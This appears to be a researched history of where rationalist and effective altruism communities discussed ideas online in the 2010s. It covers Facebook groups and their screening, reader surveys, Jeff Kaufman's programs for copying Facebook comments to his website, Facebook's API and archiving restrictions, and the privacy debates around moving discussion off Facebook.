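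The debaters might not have enjoyed reading the responses to Pace's copy. One reader wrote of "internal screaming" and wanted to make a book about metaphors compulsory reading for "these people". A moderator moved the comment off the Alignment Forum, saying he hoped everyone relevant to AI alignment could get value from discussing their work there. The Facebook debate wasn't especially polite either. Russell made jokes, and LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. But Bengio worked in the same field as both men and could summarise each side in terms they mostly accepted. In 2023 he and LeCun took opposite sides in a public debate over whether AI research is an existential threat. Pace's copy still showed Bengio's more hopeful position from four years earlier.

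A blog with open comments could offer some of the advantages of both places. Yudkowsky had asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps in the case for AI risk he denied, and Caplan answered on his EconLog page in March 2016. He accepted instrumental convergence but rejected rapid capability gain, saying that Hanson had won the foom debate, and he expected dangerous AI mainly from governments that built it on purpose. Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking whether Caplan thought a paperclip maximizer would be harmless or just that nobody would build one by accident. He wouldn't name a year for advanced AI but said he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years. Another reader pointed out that if Caplan accepted instrumental convergence, dangerous AI seemed easy to make by accident. All of these comments still have names, dates and a public address. When EconLog's editors removed somebody else's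 comment in April, they left a notice explaining why.

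## Facebook groups and friend networks, and who could get in

Yudkowsky and LeCun could start a large discussion by posting on their own walls. Most people reached only their friends that way, so they usually posted in a Facebook group when they wanted strangers to take part.

### The main effective altruism group

The largest of these groups began in November 2012 as "Effective Altruists", according to *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022). Anthis co-moderated the group for several years. Some of the movement's early members had met on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce. Most of Felicifia's users moved to social media in 2011 and 2012, and by about 2014 the Facebook group was effective altruists' main place to talk online.

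Anyone with a Facebook account could ask to join. A moderator had to approve each newcomer, including those added by existing members, but moderators used this power mainly against spam and usually let people in when unsure. The group had 6,478 members in July 2015 and more than 16,000 by 2018. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory that volunteers updated in March 2026, lists it as "active" and describes it as a place to share material, ask questions and explore the movement.

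In 2015 a member asked the administrators to rename the group "Effective Altruism". The old name described a set of people, so someone who was only curious about the subject might not feel they belonged. The request became one of the 50 most popular posts in the group's first six years, and the group later went by the new name.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* lists some of the group's bigger arguments. In March 2014 Vipul Naik argued that people earning less than about $30,000 a year should build up savings before donating, in a post that drew more than 100 comments. That August, members argued about the movement's attitudes to animal rights. In July 2015 they discussed at length a well-known trial of deworming treatment, after other researchers reanalysed its data. The same month Yudkowsky posted there against relying on "flow-through effects", the indirect benefits of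 a good deed, such as the economic growth that might follow from saving lives. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, answered in the thread. Thousands of members could follow the exchange without being friends with either man.

Some members thought growth was making the discussion worse. In late 2013 Ben Kuhn, who blogged about the movement's problems, complained that newcomers who hadn't learned its norms or standards of proof were swamping the group. Jeff Kaufman, another blogger in the movement, doubted this in *Quality of EA Discussion* (2013). He noted that people remember the past badly, but that they can reread an online group's old posts. Facebook offered no way to reach those posts except by scrolling, so he extracted a list of all 860 for others to check. He saw no clear trend in how useful or insightful they were. His list left out posts that moderators had removed and covered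 only the first year, when the group was still small.

The complaint came up again in February 2020, when JanBrauner (2020) wrote in *How do you feel about the main EA facebook group?* about avoiding the group, like YouTube comments, because the ignorance and aggression there were upsetting, and wanted stricter moderation. A second person thought comments were too hard to moderate and that thoughtful members should come back and improve them, but admitted to having drifted to the EA Forum, the movement's own public site. A third found the group unusually civil for its size, though much worse than the EA Forum or smaller Facebook groups. Three of the four people who answered said they now read the group less or hardly at all, but so few answers are weak evidence.

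### Screening in the AI safety groups

The people who ran two groups called AI Safety Discussion separated beginners from everyone else. One group is private. According to its rule, which Linsefors reproduces in the December 2024 directory *Lots of Links*, it is mainly for people who have worked with AI or machine learning or who already know the field of AI safety, and beginners should use the other group, which is open. The EA Forum's listing for the open group, *AI Safety Discussion*, describes its subject as advances in AI and how to keep AI robust and beneficial, and links to the private group and a third one, Careers in AI Safety.

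Alignment Ecosystem Development rated all three groups "semi-active" in 2026. Far more of the groups in its directory now use Discord than Facebook. None of these directories gives a founding date or member count for the three groups, so it is hard to tell how much of their discussion dates from the mid-2010s.

The private group's admission rule is fairly loose. A well-read philosopher with no technical training would qualify, and so would a machine learning researcher who thought AI risk was nonsense. It includes no method for administrators to check what an applicant knows.

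Even loose screening saves a lot of time. Suppose a researcher asks whether a new training method would make an AI more likely to resist being switched off. In an open group, some people will ask why anybody would build such a thing, or why people couldn't just pull the plug. These are reasonable questions, but somebody has to answer them politely every time new people join, and the original question may get lost. In a screened group, members can assume that everyone has heard the standard answers. They may also be franker about a colleague's work or their own half-finished ideas when the public isn't reading.

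A private Facebook group keeps outsiders from reading as well as commenting, so a student can't follow the discussion quietly for six months and join in once they understand it. Members also hear fewer objections from people who haven't accepted the field's assumptions. Beginners in the open group may be asking their questions where experts seldom visit.

Much of the benefit of a private group is available without hiding the discussion. The AI Alignment Forum restricts who can post but lets anyone read, so a beginner can watch experts argue without interrupting them. This doesn't help people who want to speak frankly in private, and it suits finished ideas better than rough ones, but it solves the problem of repeated questions, and outsiders lose much less than they would if the discussion were hidden.

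### The LessWrong group and smaller ones

Yudkowsky occasionally banned people from LessWrong's own Facebook group. There seems to be no public record of when the group began, how many members it had or what applicants had to do to get in. The best indication of its size is a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers, in which 171 people called themselves active members of the group.

Several smaller groups explained their purpose more clearly. In *LW Study Group Facebook Page*, the founder of a LessWrong study group wrote that an article looking for people to learn maths together had attracted many enthusiastic comments, but little had happened afterwards. The founder hoped a single place with regular reminders would work better. People without Facebook accounts could take part by adding their email address to a shared list. The founder also complained that useful ideas on LessWrong were scattered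 across blog posts that took a while to find, so the forum's advantage in search did not satisfy all its users.

The post *Effective Altruism and Rationalist Philosophy Discussion* announced a group with about 120 members. Its founder knew people could already discuss philosophy on LessWrong or the EA Forum, but thought they were reluctant to post there unless they put a huge amount of effort into writing something up.

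Local organisers had more practical reasons for using Facebook. In *LW SLC facebook group*, Kip (2012) suggested a Facebook group to LessWrong readers in Salt Lake City who were using a mailing list. Kip thought it would help them keep track of when and where they were meeting and let them mix with other social groups in the city. Kip was also already on Facebook all day. Another organiser of LessWrong events thought Facebook's news feed made life worse and installed software to block it, but kept using groups and event pages because they brought people to the events.

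### How many people the groups reached

In the summer of 2015, moderators of the main EA group asked new members where they had first heard of effective altruism. They messaged about 371 people who had joined over a month, and 216 replied. The most common answer was a friend, at 28%, while 16% named Facebook itself, usually its group recommendations. The philosopher Peter Singer accounted for 12%, as did LessWrong, Yudkowsky and related sources combined. Some people gave more than one answer.

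By comparison, 13% of respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey had found the forum by following a link, 13% had heard of it from a friend, and 6% had used a search engine. The two surveys asked different questions, but they suggest that Facebook's recommendations brought strangers to the EA group at least as effectively as search engines brought them to LessWrong. Facebook users could easily come across a group even if it barely appeared in Google's results.

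The moderators warned that the membership figure included many fake accounts, whose owners joined groups to look credible. One moderator had estimated that 80% of the accounts trying to join were fake, and another thought it was about 30%. They had blocked 403 accounts since the group began, nearly all for spam. The fake accounts presumably didn't answer a question about effective altruism, so they distort the membership figure much more than the percentages based on the answers.

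Slightly more than half of the roughly 2,600 respondents to the 2018 EA Survey belonged to the Facebook group. Nearly 40% belonged to a local EA group, and about 20% were members of the EA Forum. About as many were members of LessWrong, but only 165 people belonged to both the Forum and LessWrong.

The Facebook group's administrators said that about 57% of its 16,000 members, or about 9,000 people, were active. The EA Forum had an estimated 500 active members. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a person can count as active on Facebook without writing anything.

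More than 83% of the EA Forum members in the survey also belonged to the Facebook group, but the survey's totals imply that about two thirds of the Facebook group's members were not on the EA Forum. The analysts sorted respondents into seven clusters by membership. Two clusters, together about 35% of respondents, consisted largely of people in the Facebook group or a local group but not on the EA Forum or LessWrong.

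This wide reach was less useful for AI risk than it looks. Global poverty was the most popular cause in both of those clusters. AI was the most popular cause in only three of the seven clusters, and the members of those three either took part in many groups or were mainly on LessWrong. So the people who cared most about AI could often have read the same arguments on a public forum. But anyone who wanted to persuade effective altruists who didn't yet care about AI was much more likely to find them on Facebook.

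### Where LessWrong's readers had gone by 2016

The 2016 survey asked LessWrong's readers where they now spent their time. Its organisers invited people from the blogs and social media to which the forum's users had moved, as well as those still there, and got 3,083 responses, more than twice as many as the previous survey. About 85% of those who answered a question about commenting had not commented on LessWrong at all that year. The survey also listed various communities and asked people to tick those in which they were active. There were 1,950 usable answers to this question:

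| Community | Active members | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 10% |
| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 9% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 8% |
| Rationalist Twitter | 59 | 3% |

Some people probably ticked both Facebook options, so between 9% and 16% of respondents were active on Facebook. By this measure, Scott Alexander's blog had done far more than Facebook to replace LessWrong.

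Facebook looks more important in the answers about reading. Yudkowsky's page had 325 regular readers among the respondents, or 19% of those who answered, while LessWrong had 239, or 13%. LessWrong had more occasional readers, at 36% against 18%. Yudkowsky's page had more than twice as many regular readers as rationalist Facebook had active members, so many people must have read him there without joining in. But 14% had never heard of the page, though they were connected enough to the community to find the survey.

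All these percentages depend on who saw the survey and chose to fill it in. If many people reached it through a link on one blog, for example, that blog will look more popular than it was. The EA group's moderators suspected a similar problem with an earlier EA survey, in which LessWrong was the most common route into the movement. LessWrong had displayed a prominent link to that survey, and the group's new members named LessWrong less often, though still fairly often.

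The wording also caused problems. In another question, 668 people said they had never left LessWrong, but only 353 called themselves active there. The survey's author guessed that some of them thought the question was about the community rather than the website. Deliberate nonsense answers were apparently rare. The author had invented a blog to catch people who claimed to read everything, and only two respondents said they read it regularly.

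A survey like this can compare the audiences of LessWrong, Facebook and Slate Star Codex. It gives little indication of how many people lost touch when discussion moved away from LessWrong, because those people were among the least likely to hear about the survey.

### Discussion among friends

In a LessWrong discussion in 2015, a writer said that many rationalists now shared their ideas with friends, at home or on Facebook, and had lost the urge to post for strangers. A reader who had followed Overcoming Bias since before LessWrong existed replied, "I don't like this." The reader still wanted to read what these people wrote, but had no time for the socialising needed even to learn where they were posting, and felt left behind.

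This reader wasn't asking to join the conversation, so easier registration or commenting wouldn't have helped. Another participant offered to revive a digest of posts from rationalists' blogs, which had run for a few weeks that March before lapsing. Someone else set up a Reddit page to collect links. Both could work well enough for blogs but could do little about a Facebook post that only the writer's friends could see, since copying it without permission would have betrayed the writer's trust.

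People still had good reasons to write for their friends. Later that year, in the comments on Vaniver's post about LessWrong's future, one user wondered whether Yudkowsky had moved to Facebook to keep his audience small. Another thought privacy wasn't a big factor, and said that on Facebook people could post anything from an odd thought to a long essay without polishing it first, get kinder comments, and block people. This user was having some of their best discussions there.

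A third user found commenting on Facebook aggravating because their comments appeared in the feeds of friends outside the community. A friend from middle school would sometimes follow the user into a discussion and add something unhelpful. The user cringed to think that a friend from LessWrong might notice who the mutual friend was. The obvious remedy was to unfriend everyone who didn't read LessWrong, but the user found this "unsatisfactory for many reasons".

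The school friend's arrival was embarrassing, but it was also a way for an outsider to come across the community's ideas. Robert Wiblin of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2015 that each extra like on one of its Facebook posts put the post into another 100 to 200 people's feeds and brought another 2 to 6 clicks. His estimate survives because a volunteer included it in *EA Facebook Group Greatest Hits* (2018), a list of the main EA group's most popular posts. The volunteer had to use a program to extract the posts from Facebook, since the administrators apparently had no tool for listing them. The list identifies most of the writers only by their initials.

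A circle of friends could also be more varied than a forum. One LessWrong user thought certain worldviews were overrepresented there, and that these weren't the ones the user most wanted to hear from. The user suspected the whole problem might be that their friends weren't on LessWrong. For someone in this position, posting on the forum would have meant talking to more strangers and fewer of the people whose opinions they valued.

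### Whether Facebook let in more people than it kept out

The main EA Facebook group was easy to join for anyone willing to use Facebook, and the 2018 survey shows that many of its members used neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum. When some people later called for effective altruists to leave Facebook, one member objected that many people made their plans and met their friends there, and would be less likely to stay involved if the movement left.

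Some people joined reluctantly. One person who answered JanBrauner's question had opened a Facebook account only because so much of the movement's communication seemed to happen there, found this somewhat annoying, and then almost never read the group. Any survey would count this person as a member, but the group's figures leave out people who refused to open an account, as kilobug did. The figures therefore make Facebook look a little more welcoming than it was.

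More people could have read the private AI safety group and friends-only posts if they had been on a public forum. The restriction mainly benefited the participants, who could write more freely. That may have justified the smaller readership if they would otherwise have written nothing. But an outsider who opened an account could read only public posts and groups that would admit them. To read the rest, they first had to become friends with the writers, which was much easier for someone who already lived in the Bay Area or went to the same parties.

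## Jeff Kaufman's attempts to copy Facebook comments to the open web

Jeff Kaufman, the programmer and blogger who made the 2013 list of posts in the main EA group, has been copying discussions out of Facebook since 2011. He publishes essays on his own website, which has no comment form, and also posts them to Facebook, where his friends comment. A program copies those comments to his website and shows them under the essay, so people who refuse to use Facebook can still read them. Other people copied a few notable debates by hand, but Kaufman wanted to copy the discussion under all his posts.

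### The first program and its rewrite

Kaufman was annoyed that his readers' discussions were scattered across different sites. In *External Comment Integration*, Kaufman (2011) wanted readers to be able to see the comments without logging in to anything. The program also had to run somewhere other than his blog host, which couldn't run it.

When someone opened an essay, the page requested the comments from a small program on another server. The program fetched them through Facebook's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. It used a token that showed it was acting for Kaufman, then turned Facebook's response into part of a web page and sent it to the reader. Kaufman had to enter the Facebook ID number of each post himself.

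The token gave the program Kaufman's view of Facebook. Kaufman (2011) explained in *Facebook Privacy and Apps* that an app approved by one person could access things that person's friends had not made public. Friends could prevent this only by opting out of all Facebook apps, which also disabled Facebook's chat. Comments by people who had opted out were visible to Kaufman on Facebook but missing from his website.

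He soon added comments from Google Plus, Google's new rival to Facebook, but the program requested them only after Facebook had responded. Readers saw no comments until both sites had responded, and none at all if either request failed. A popular essay could also overwhelm the program, because every visit set off new requests.

Kaufman (2012), in *External Comment Integration Rewrite*, fixed this by requesting each site's comments separately and storing the results for five minutes. If 1,000 people read an essay in an hour, the old program would request comments from Facebook 1,000 times, and the new one about 12 times. The new version also collected comments from LessWrong and Reddit. Later the same day he changed it again to show readers any stored comments immediately while it checked for new ones.

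The next failure involved Notes, Facebook's feature for longer writing. In February 2011 Facebook limited ordinary posts to about 420 characters and suggested a note to anyone who tried to write more. Kaufman stopped using notes in August 2011, but in March 2013 he noticed that the API no longer returned the comments on his old ones. He used a program to extract the comments from the web pages and saved them in a file. Since nobody was adding comments any more, he thought this was a fine compromise. Facebook stopped letting people create notes in October 2020.

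### Facebook restricts its API

The kind of access that Kaufman's program relied on also led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a Facebook app that gave users a personality test. About 270,000 people used it, and it allegedly collected data on tens of millions of their friends. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, allegedly used the data to target campaigns, including the 2016 US presidential election. The scandal broke in March 2018, although Facebook had stopped giving apps this access to friends' data by 2015.

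On 4 April 2018 Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, estimated that the scandal had affected up to 87 million people and announced new limits on nearly every kind of data that apps could request (*An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, 2018). According to *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (Archibong, 2018), apps that used the Groups API lost access that day and needed approval from both Facebook and a group's administrator to get it back. Even then, the API no longer supplied the names of people who had written posts and comments, unless they agreed. Anyone repeating Kaufman's survey of the EA group through the API would have had trouble telling who was arguing with whom. Facebook shut down the Groups API in 2024.

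Bridgy, a free service for people with their own websites, did much the same job as Kaufman's program. It could publish their posts to Facebook and copy the comments and likes back to their sites. In May 2018 comments largely stopped coming through, because Bridgy could now access only those written by other Bridgy users. *Turning off Facebook for Bridgy* called Facebook's efforts to improve privacy "laudable", but announced that Bridgy would end its Facebook support entirely. Publishing worked until 1 August, when Facebook withdrew the permission it required.

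The same restriction would have made Kaufman's original design nearly useless. According to IndieWeb, a wiki for people who run their own websites, the API now returned comments only from people who had logged in to the requesting app. Kaufman's friends had no reason to log in to his program, so it would have found few comments except his own.

Bridgy's developers tried to continue without the API. They asked users to forward Facebook's notification emails, from which Bridgy could extract the comments, but many users couldn't get Facebook to send the emails. Then they tried scraping the mobile site. This worked until Facebook recognised their program and blocked it, even though they kept changing its internet address and disguised it as an ordinary browser. *Bridgy browser extension for Facebook* (2021) describes their way around the block, a new version that runs inside the user's own browser,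 where the user has already logged in. An early tester reported that it had found 4 comments and 28 reactions on 5 posts, but that they weren't reaching the website.

Academic researchers also lost their tools. *Facebook's data lockdown is a disaster for academic researchers* (Bastos and Walker, 2018) listed five software packages that the restrictions had made useless, and said it was now virtually impossible to study Facebook at scale. It noted that researchers already wrote far too much about Twitter relative to its importance, because Twitter's data was easier to get. The same bias could affect anyone who studies how people discussed AI risk in the 2010s.

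The Cambridge Analytica scandal can't explain all of these limits. Bastos and Walker noted that Facebook had imposed several in February 2018, before the scandal. In mid-March Tim (2018), a developer of one of the five packages, warned other researchers in *Tool to extract Facebook comment thread* that they could no longer collect comments from a public page without its owner's help. Kaufman later gave a commercial explanation, saying that Facebook wants to keep people's content on its own site as a defence against competitors. Both motives are plausible, since the privacy problem was real and Facebook also benefited from making its users' conversations hard to move.

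Facebook also made public posts harder to search. The 2018 changes ended API searches for people, pages, groups and events. In 2019 Facebook disabled a method that journalists and investigators had used to search public posts by typing specially written URLs into a browser. Kaufman (2024), in *Trying Bluesky*, complained that Facebook had no good search "because people find it creepy". If he was right, users' discomfort with search is at least part of the reason old arguments are hard to find.

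For many years Facebook offered a *Comments Plugin*, which let website owners add a box where visitors could comment using their Facebook accounts. Le and Lin (2025) announced in *Platform Evolution* that Facebook would discontinue this plugin and the Like button for other websites on 10 February 2026, because fewer people were using them. Facebook shrank the boxes to nothing instead of deleting them, so readers saw no error message and might never know there had been a discussion. Threads on Facebook itself were unaffected. Kaufman would have had little use for the plugin anyway, since he wanted to include people who avoided Facebook.

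### A browser that wasn't logged in

By October 2019, all of Kaufman's sources of comments had failed. Google Plus had closed, LessWrong and the EA Forum had moved to new software, and his connections to Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, had broken. The Facebook connection had stopped working about a year after he last fixed it, though he didn't say why.

*Comments are back!* (Kaufman, 2019) describes how Kaufman restored comments from four sites. For Google Plus, he used a frozen copy from his last backup. The new LessWrong and EA Forum had an API that supplied comments whenever a reader opened an essay. For Facebook, he used Selenium, a tool that lets a program control a web browser, to open his public posts without logging in and save the comments in an archive. This was so slow that new comments took weeks to appear on his website.

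A reader who wanted to join the discussion would have found it long finished, so the copy no longer put Kaufman's website readers in the same conversation as his Facebook friends. It was still useful to someone who found the essay a year later. LessWrong had also broken his program, but it replaced the old connection with a better one.

In mid-November 2024, Kaufman wrote that Facebook had broken his program so often that he had stopped fixing it. Two weeks later, he announced a new exporter in *Exporting Facebook Comments, Again* (Kaufman, 2024) and used it to fill the gaps back to June 2019. Facebook doesn't design its pages for programs to read, so the new program relied on accidental features that Facebook could change at any time, and Kaufman didn't expect the exporter to keep working.

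The new exporter didn't save comments' timestamps or links to them on Facebook, because Kaufman couldn't find an easy way to get either. Readers can still follow an argument, but they can't tell whether someone replied within ten minutes or a month later, when they knew how things had turned out. Someone checking what a person had predicted about AlphaGo, for example, would need the date. The missing links also make it harder to check copied comments against the originals.

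### Who can read a thread without an account

Bridgy's developer and Kaufman seem to contradict each other. The developer wrote in 2018 that people had to log in to see even public posts, on both the ordinary and mobile sites. Kaufman wrote in 2024 that Facebook would show all the comments on a post to anyone who dismissed a popup and clicked "show more" and "see replies" a few times.

They were probably both accurately describing what Facebook showed them. Facebook is much more suspicious of a program that requests many pages than of a person who opens one. Bridgy was collecting comments for many people at once, while Kaufman was using a normal browser to open his own posts and was willing to wait weeks for the results.

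Facebook also seems to have changed its rules in 2019, which fits with Kaufman's success that October. Archive-It is a service that the Internet Archive runs for libraries and other institutions. Its *Facebook update* says that it logged in to Facebook by default from 2016 until summer 2019, using an account named "Charlie Archivist". It stopped because of changes at Facebook, and now recommends that its customers don't log in.

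By the 2020s a company with enough resources could collect public Facebook data on a large scale without logging in. Bright Data, an Israeli company, did so, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, sued it. A program working this way had to avoid being detected as automated.

In 2026 a person without an account can probably still read a public post and its comments if they have the link, but they can't use Facebook's search to find it. Friends-only posts and discussions in private groups are closed to them, as well as to search engines and public archives.

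A search engine may index the text of a public wall post but will miss much of the discussion. Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its search results, runs the code on a page but doesn't click buttons, so it doesn't load comments hidden behind "see replies". Someone who searches for a sentence from a long Facebook thread is therefore more likely to find a copy than the original.

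The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, has even more trouble capturing Facebook. Archive-It warns that recent captures of Facebook groups and organisations' pages show only a blank page with a logo. Before about April 2025, Facebook blocked such captures from time to time, and those that succeeded often showed only the top post. Clicking on the comments did nothing. Archive-It can sometimes capture an individual post, so saving a thread's own address is more likely to work than saving the writer's wall.

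Facebook's design causes part of the difficulty. inkdroid's *Fuzzy Matching* (2020) explains that a Facebook page sends most of its requests for data to a single web address. A message sent with each request specifies which data to return. A web archive normally files each piece of data under its address. On Facebook, the post, the first comments and the hidden replies can all have the same address, so the archive has to work out which one the page requested.

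Even when an archive has saved a Facebook discussion in full, visitors may not be able to read it. Ed Summers, a web archivist who posts as edsu (2025), tested two good archiving tools on Facebook posts. Sometimes a tool had saved the comments and supplied them correctly, but Facebook's code seemed to prevent them from appearing.

Meta still lets approved researchers retrieve comments with a program inside a secure environment, as its *Guide to Facebook comments data* describes. This helps someone study how millions of people talk about a subject, but it doesn't help an ordinary reader follow a link to an argument from 2015.

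### What Kaufman's comment count can show

The day after he announced the 2024 exporter, Kaufman used his updated archive to compare the number of replies he got on different sites. *Commenting Patterns by Platform* (Kaufman 2024) covers only the four sites where he had at some point posted everything he wrote. He left out the EA Forum, where he posted only selected essays, and his occasional LessWrong posts from before he began posting everything there.

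On average, Kaufman's posts on LessWrong received 40% as many comments as the same posts on Facebook. Google Plus matched Facebook when he joined it in July 2011 but didn't keep up. He counted 69 people who commented there in the first six months. Only one of them worked for Google, though two more, including Kaufman, later joined the company. Mastodon, which many people tried in 2022 as an alternative to Twitter, never produced much discussion for him.

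This comparison is strong mainly because Kaufman posted the same essays on LessWrong and Facebook. The 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers found about twice as many active members on LessWrong as on rationalist Facebook, but it couldn't show how each group would respond to the same essay. Kaufman also divided the number of comments by the number of posts to account for changes in how often he wrote. He wrote much less when his children were small, and nearly every day in December 2019 and autumn 2022.

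The figure is much weaker evidence about the rationalist community. Kaufman said he was measuring his "immediate social network", which includes many people from college and from contra dancing, a kind of folk dance. He also writes about subjects that are unusual on LessWrong. A comment on a post about a dance weekend adds to Facebook's total but has nothing to do with AI risk. Someone whose friends were mostly AI researchers could easily get a different result.

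The comparison also doesn't cover the years when LessWrong was nearly empty, because Kaufman started posting everything there only after the forum had recovered. The 40% figure therefore can't show how many replies a writer would have lost by choosing LessWrong over Facebook in 2015. It doesn't measure quality either, since a joke counts as much as a careful objection.

Still, 40% is a lot for a forum where he didn't choose his audience and most readers weren't his friends. It also suggests that a writer didn't have to choose between Facebook and LessWrong. Kaufman kept his Facebook discussions, gained others on LessWrong, and copied both to his website. In *Cross-posting to Substack* (Kaufman, 2025), he was still planning to do the same with comments from newsletter readers.

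### The case against copying

Some people commented on Facebook because they didn't want strangers to read what they wrote. One reader made this point in a comment on *Follow up on commenting, and Facebook* (2010), which favoured public comments that other people could trace. The reader sympathised with these people but doubted that Facebook gave them much privacy.

Hacking Christianity's *Why we won't use Facebook's new commenting system* (2011) gives a more specific example. Facebook's system would copy comments between a blog and the blogger's Facebook page. The blogger, a member of the clergy, turned it down partly because friends commented freely on the Facebook page, knowing that it had strict privacy settings and that parishioners wouldn't see what they said. Copying their comments to the blog would have exposed conversations they had good reason to consider private.

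Kaufman's situation was different because he copied discussions of public posts. But people replying to a friend may not think about whether the post is public, and a comment that anyone could read is still hard to find if search engines don't show it. Commenters may reasonably expect that few people will see their remarks after a day or two, but a copy keeps those remarks next to an essay that strangers will go on reading for years.

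The first person to object to Kaufman's program, in 2011, worried that it would make their Facebook account easier to connect with their offline identity. Kaufman added them to a list of people whose comments the program would leave out, and offered to do the same for anyone else.

A bigger problem appeared by 2014, when Google had begun to run more of the code on web pages, including the code that loaded Kaufman's copied comments. As a result, people who searched for their own names were surprised to find things they had said on Facebook. Kaufman also learned that many people had apparently avoided commenting because they didn't want their full names attached to his posts (*Comments Are Now First Names*, 2014).

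Kaufman responded by removing surnames from all the copied comments, old and new. This made some exchanges harder to follow, for example when two people called Ben were arguing, but he thought that was worth it if more people felt comfortable commenting. He still offered to use a nickname or initials, or to leave someone's comments out. By 2019 he used first names for comments from social networks and full names for those from LessWrong and the EA Forum, where people had written for a public forum. He always showed his own full name.

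The first-name rule solves the problem people had complained about, since searching for someone's full name no longer turns up the copy. Commenters still aren't anonymous, because readers can often find their full names on the original Facebook post.

The opt-out also has limits. People have to know that the copy exists before they can ask Kaufman to leave them out, and by then Google may already have indexed it. In 2024 he had to match people on his opt-out list by name instead of by Facebook's permanent user numbers, which he said was less reliable. People change their names, and two people can have the same name.

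When Kaufman leaves out a comment, he shows a note in its place saying that the user has asked him not to include their comments. Readers can therefore see that part of the conversation is missing, whereas a comment deleted from Yudkowsky's wall left no sign that it had been there.

The logged-out browser was slower than the API but protected people's privacy better. The 2011 program used Kaufman's access as a friend, so it could publish something strangers weren't supposed to see. From 2019 the program could copy only what Facebook showed to everyone. This answers the charge that Kaufman was revealing private comments, but not the objection that people expected their public comments to be forgotten.

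In 2018, when somebody suggested connecting LessWrong to Facebook the way Kaufman had, one of the forum's developers questioned whether it was legal to copy people's comments without their direct consent, and what would count as consent. The worry was reasonable, because a forum would be copying comments from thousands of people who might never have heard of it, while a blogger who copies his friends' replies can settle most complaints with an apology.

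In January 2024, a court answered another part of the question in Meta's case against Bright Data. McCarthy (2024) explained in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* that Judge Edward Chen found Facebook's ban on scraping applied only to people who were using Facebook through an account. Facebook's 2009 terms had explicitly covered visitors without an account, but the company had since removed that clause. Chen also found that Bright Data had not broken the terms while it still had accounts, because it used them for marketing and scraped only while logged out.

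Kaufman would find it harder than Bright Data to argue that his copying has nothing to do with his account, since he uses the account to publish the posts whose comments he copies. The ruling also covered only Meta's contract with its users. McCarthy wondered why Meta had not made a copyright claim as well, and whether it could rewrite its terms. The case did not decide whether the people who wrote the comments could object, which was what had worried LessWrong's developer.

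## Attempts to move the discussion off Facebook, 2017 to 2018

In April 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger in the rationalist community, published two essays urging people to stop holding discussions on Facebook. He set out his complaints in one and recommended replacements in the other. Kaufman's program, by contrast, copied comments that people had already written on Facebook.

Many of Mowshowitz's complaints were about the news feed. Facebook's software decided what each person saw, so a friend might never see a post, though its writer would often assume they had read it. He said people assumed this about him even after he had told them several times that he never looked at Facebook. Anyone who took a week off had trouble finding what they had missed, while on Twitter, which he described as strictly chronological, they could scroll back to where they had stopped. He also thought the feed trained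 people to keep checking for something new.

Mowshowitz's standards for a good medium mostly followed from these complaints. People should have few places to check, know when they have seen everything they care about, and be able to leave things for later without losing them. They should agree on which messages everybody is expected to have read. Anything of lasting use should go where others can find and build on it. A medium should also reach the people the writer wants to reach, which he admitted was why many people who knew better still used Facebook.

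He recommended a different medium for each purpose:

| Purpose | Mowshowitz's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Essays, and anything public that will matter in a week | A personal blog, or a community blog where the piece fits |
| Following other people's writing | An RSS reader, a program that lists new posts from sites the reader has chosen |
| Short remarks and talking to strangers | Twitter |
| News that friends need, but not immediately | Email |
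| Conversation in real time | Meeting in person, or else a video or phone call |
| Invitations and contact details | Facebook |

Under one rule, people were at fault if they overlooked a message in their email inbox, but the sender was at fault if the news had been posted only on Facebook. Mowshowitz accepted people posting links to their essays on Facebook, provided they felt bad about doing so.

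### The case for a place that is hard to search

One blog post in reply, *On Social Spaces* (24 April 2017), agreed that Facebook was trying to take up more and more of people's time and that more people should have blogs. But it said a blog and a public Twitter account couldn't replace Facebook, because the wrong people could find them too easily. For some kinds of communication, it said, "not having a search function is a feature".

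The blogger worried that a conservative uncle would find new posts within minutes, and that hostile strangers would dig up old ones a decade later. Twitter users could hide all their posts from people they hadn't approved, but unlike Facebook users they couldn't show different posts to different people.

Blogs also made people feel they had to say something important. On Facebook, the blogger could type into a small box and press Enter, which felt like talking at a party. Several friendships had become closer through these conversations. The reply had started as a Facebook comment, and the blogger doubted they would have thought to write it otherwise. If this is common, losing Facebook as a place to try out ideas could also mean fewer blog posts.

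Mowshowitz conceded in the comments that Facebook might still be the only option for casual, private conversation, and said he respected people who used it just for that. But he didn't believe it was very private. He considered a post that goes to hundreds or thousands of people basically public, and outside small secret groups he wouldn't write anything there that he would mind seeing on a public forum. The blogger replied that they commented only on friends-only posts and wrote mostly for a hand-picked list. They didn't much mind strangers reading their posts and comments, but they did mind relatives, former teachers and people from school reading them.

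Both of them had a point, because they were worried about different readers. Facebook's settings work fairly well for hiding posts from a relative who isn't looking very hard, but they can't stop one of several hundred friends from taking a screenshot.

The blogger had also seen several groups of friends try to change platforms:

- The blogger persuaded a number of rationalists on Tumblr to try Diaspora, an open-source social network. It had bugs and lacked features they liked, and they soon went back.
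- Between 20 and 30 people joined a party chat on the messaging app Signal. Whenever someone changed devices, everybody got a notice about verifying that person's security number. For a while each message appeared at least four times, and some iPhone and iPad users kept getting notifications after they had tried to leave.
- The blogger's closest friends moved to Telegram, another messaging app, because it let them make their own stickers. They stayed because it was fast and worked well on poor connections.

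The blogger concluded from this that getting people to try a new venue is easier than most people think, but keeping them there is harder. The blogger also thought that people would tolerate only so many experiments, so each failure would make the next attempt harder. If the community took Mowshowitz's advice, the blogger predicted, it would soon return to its usual mix of Facebook, Tumblr and blogs.

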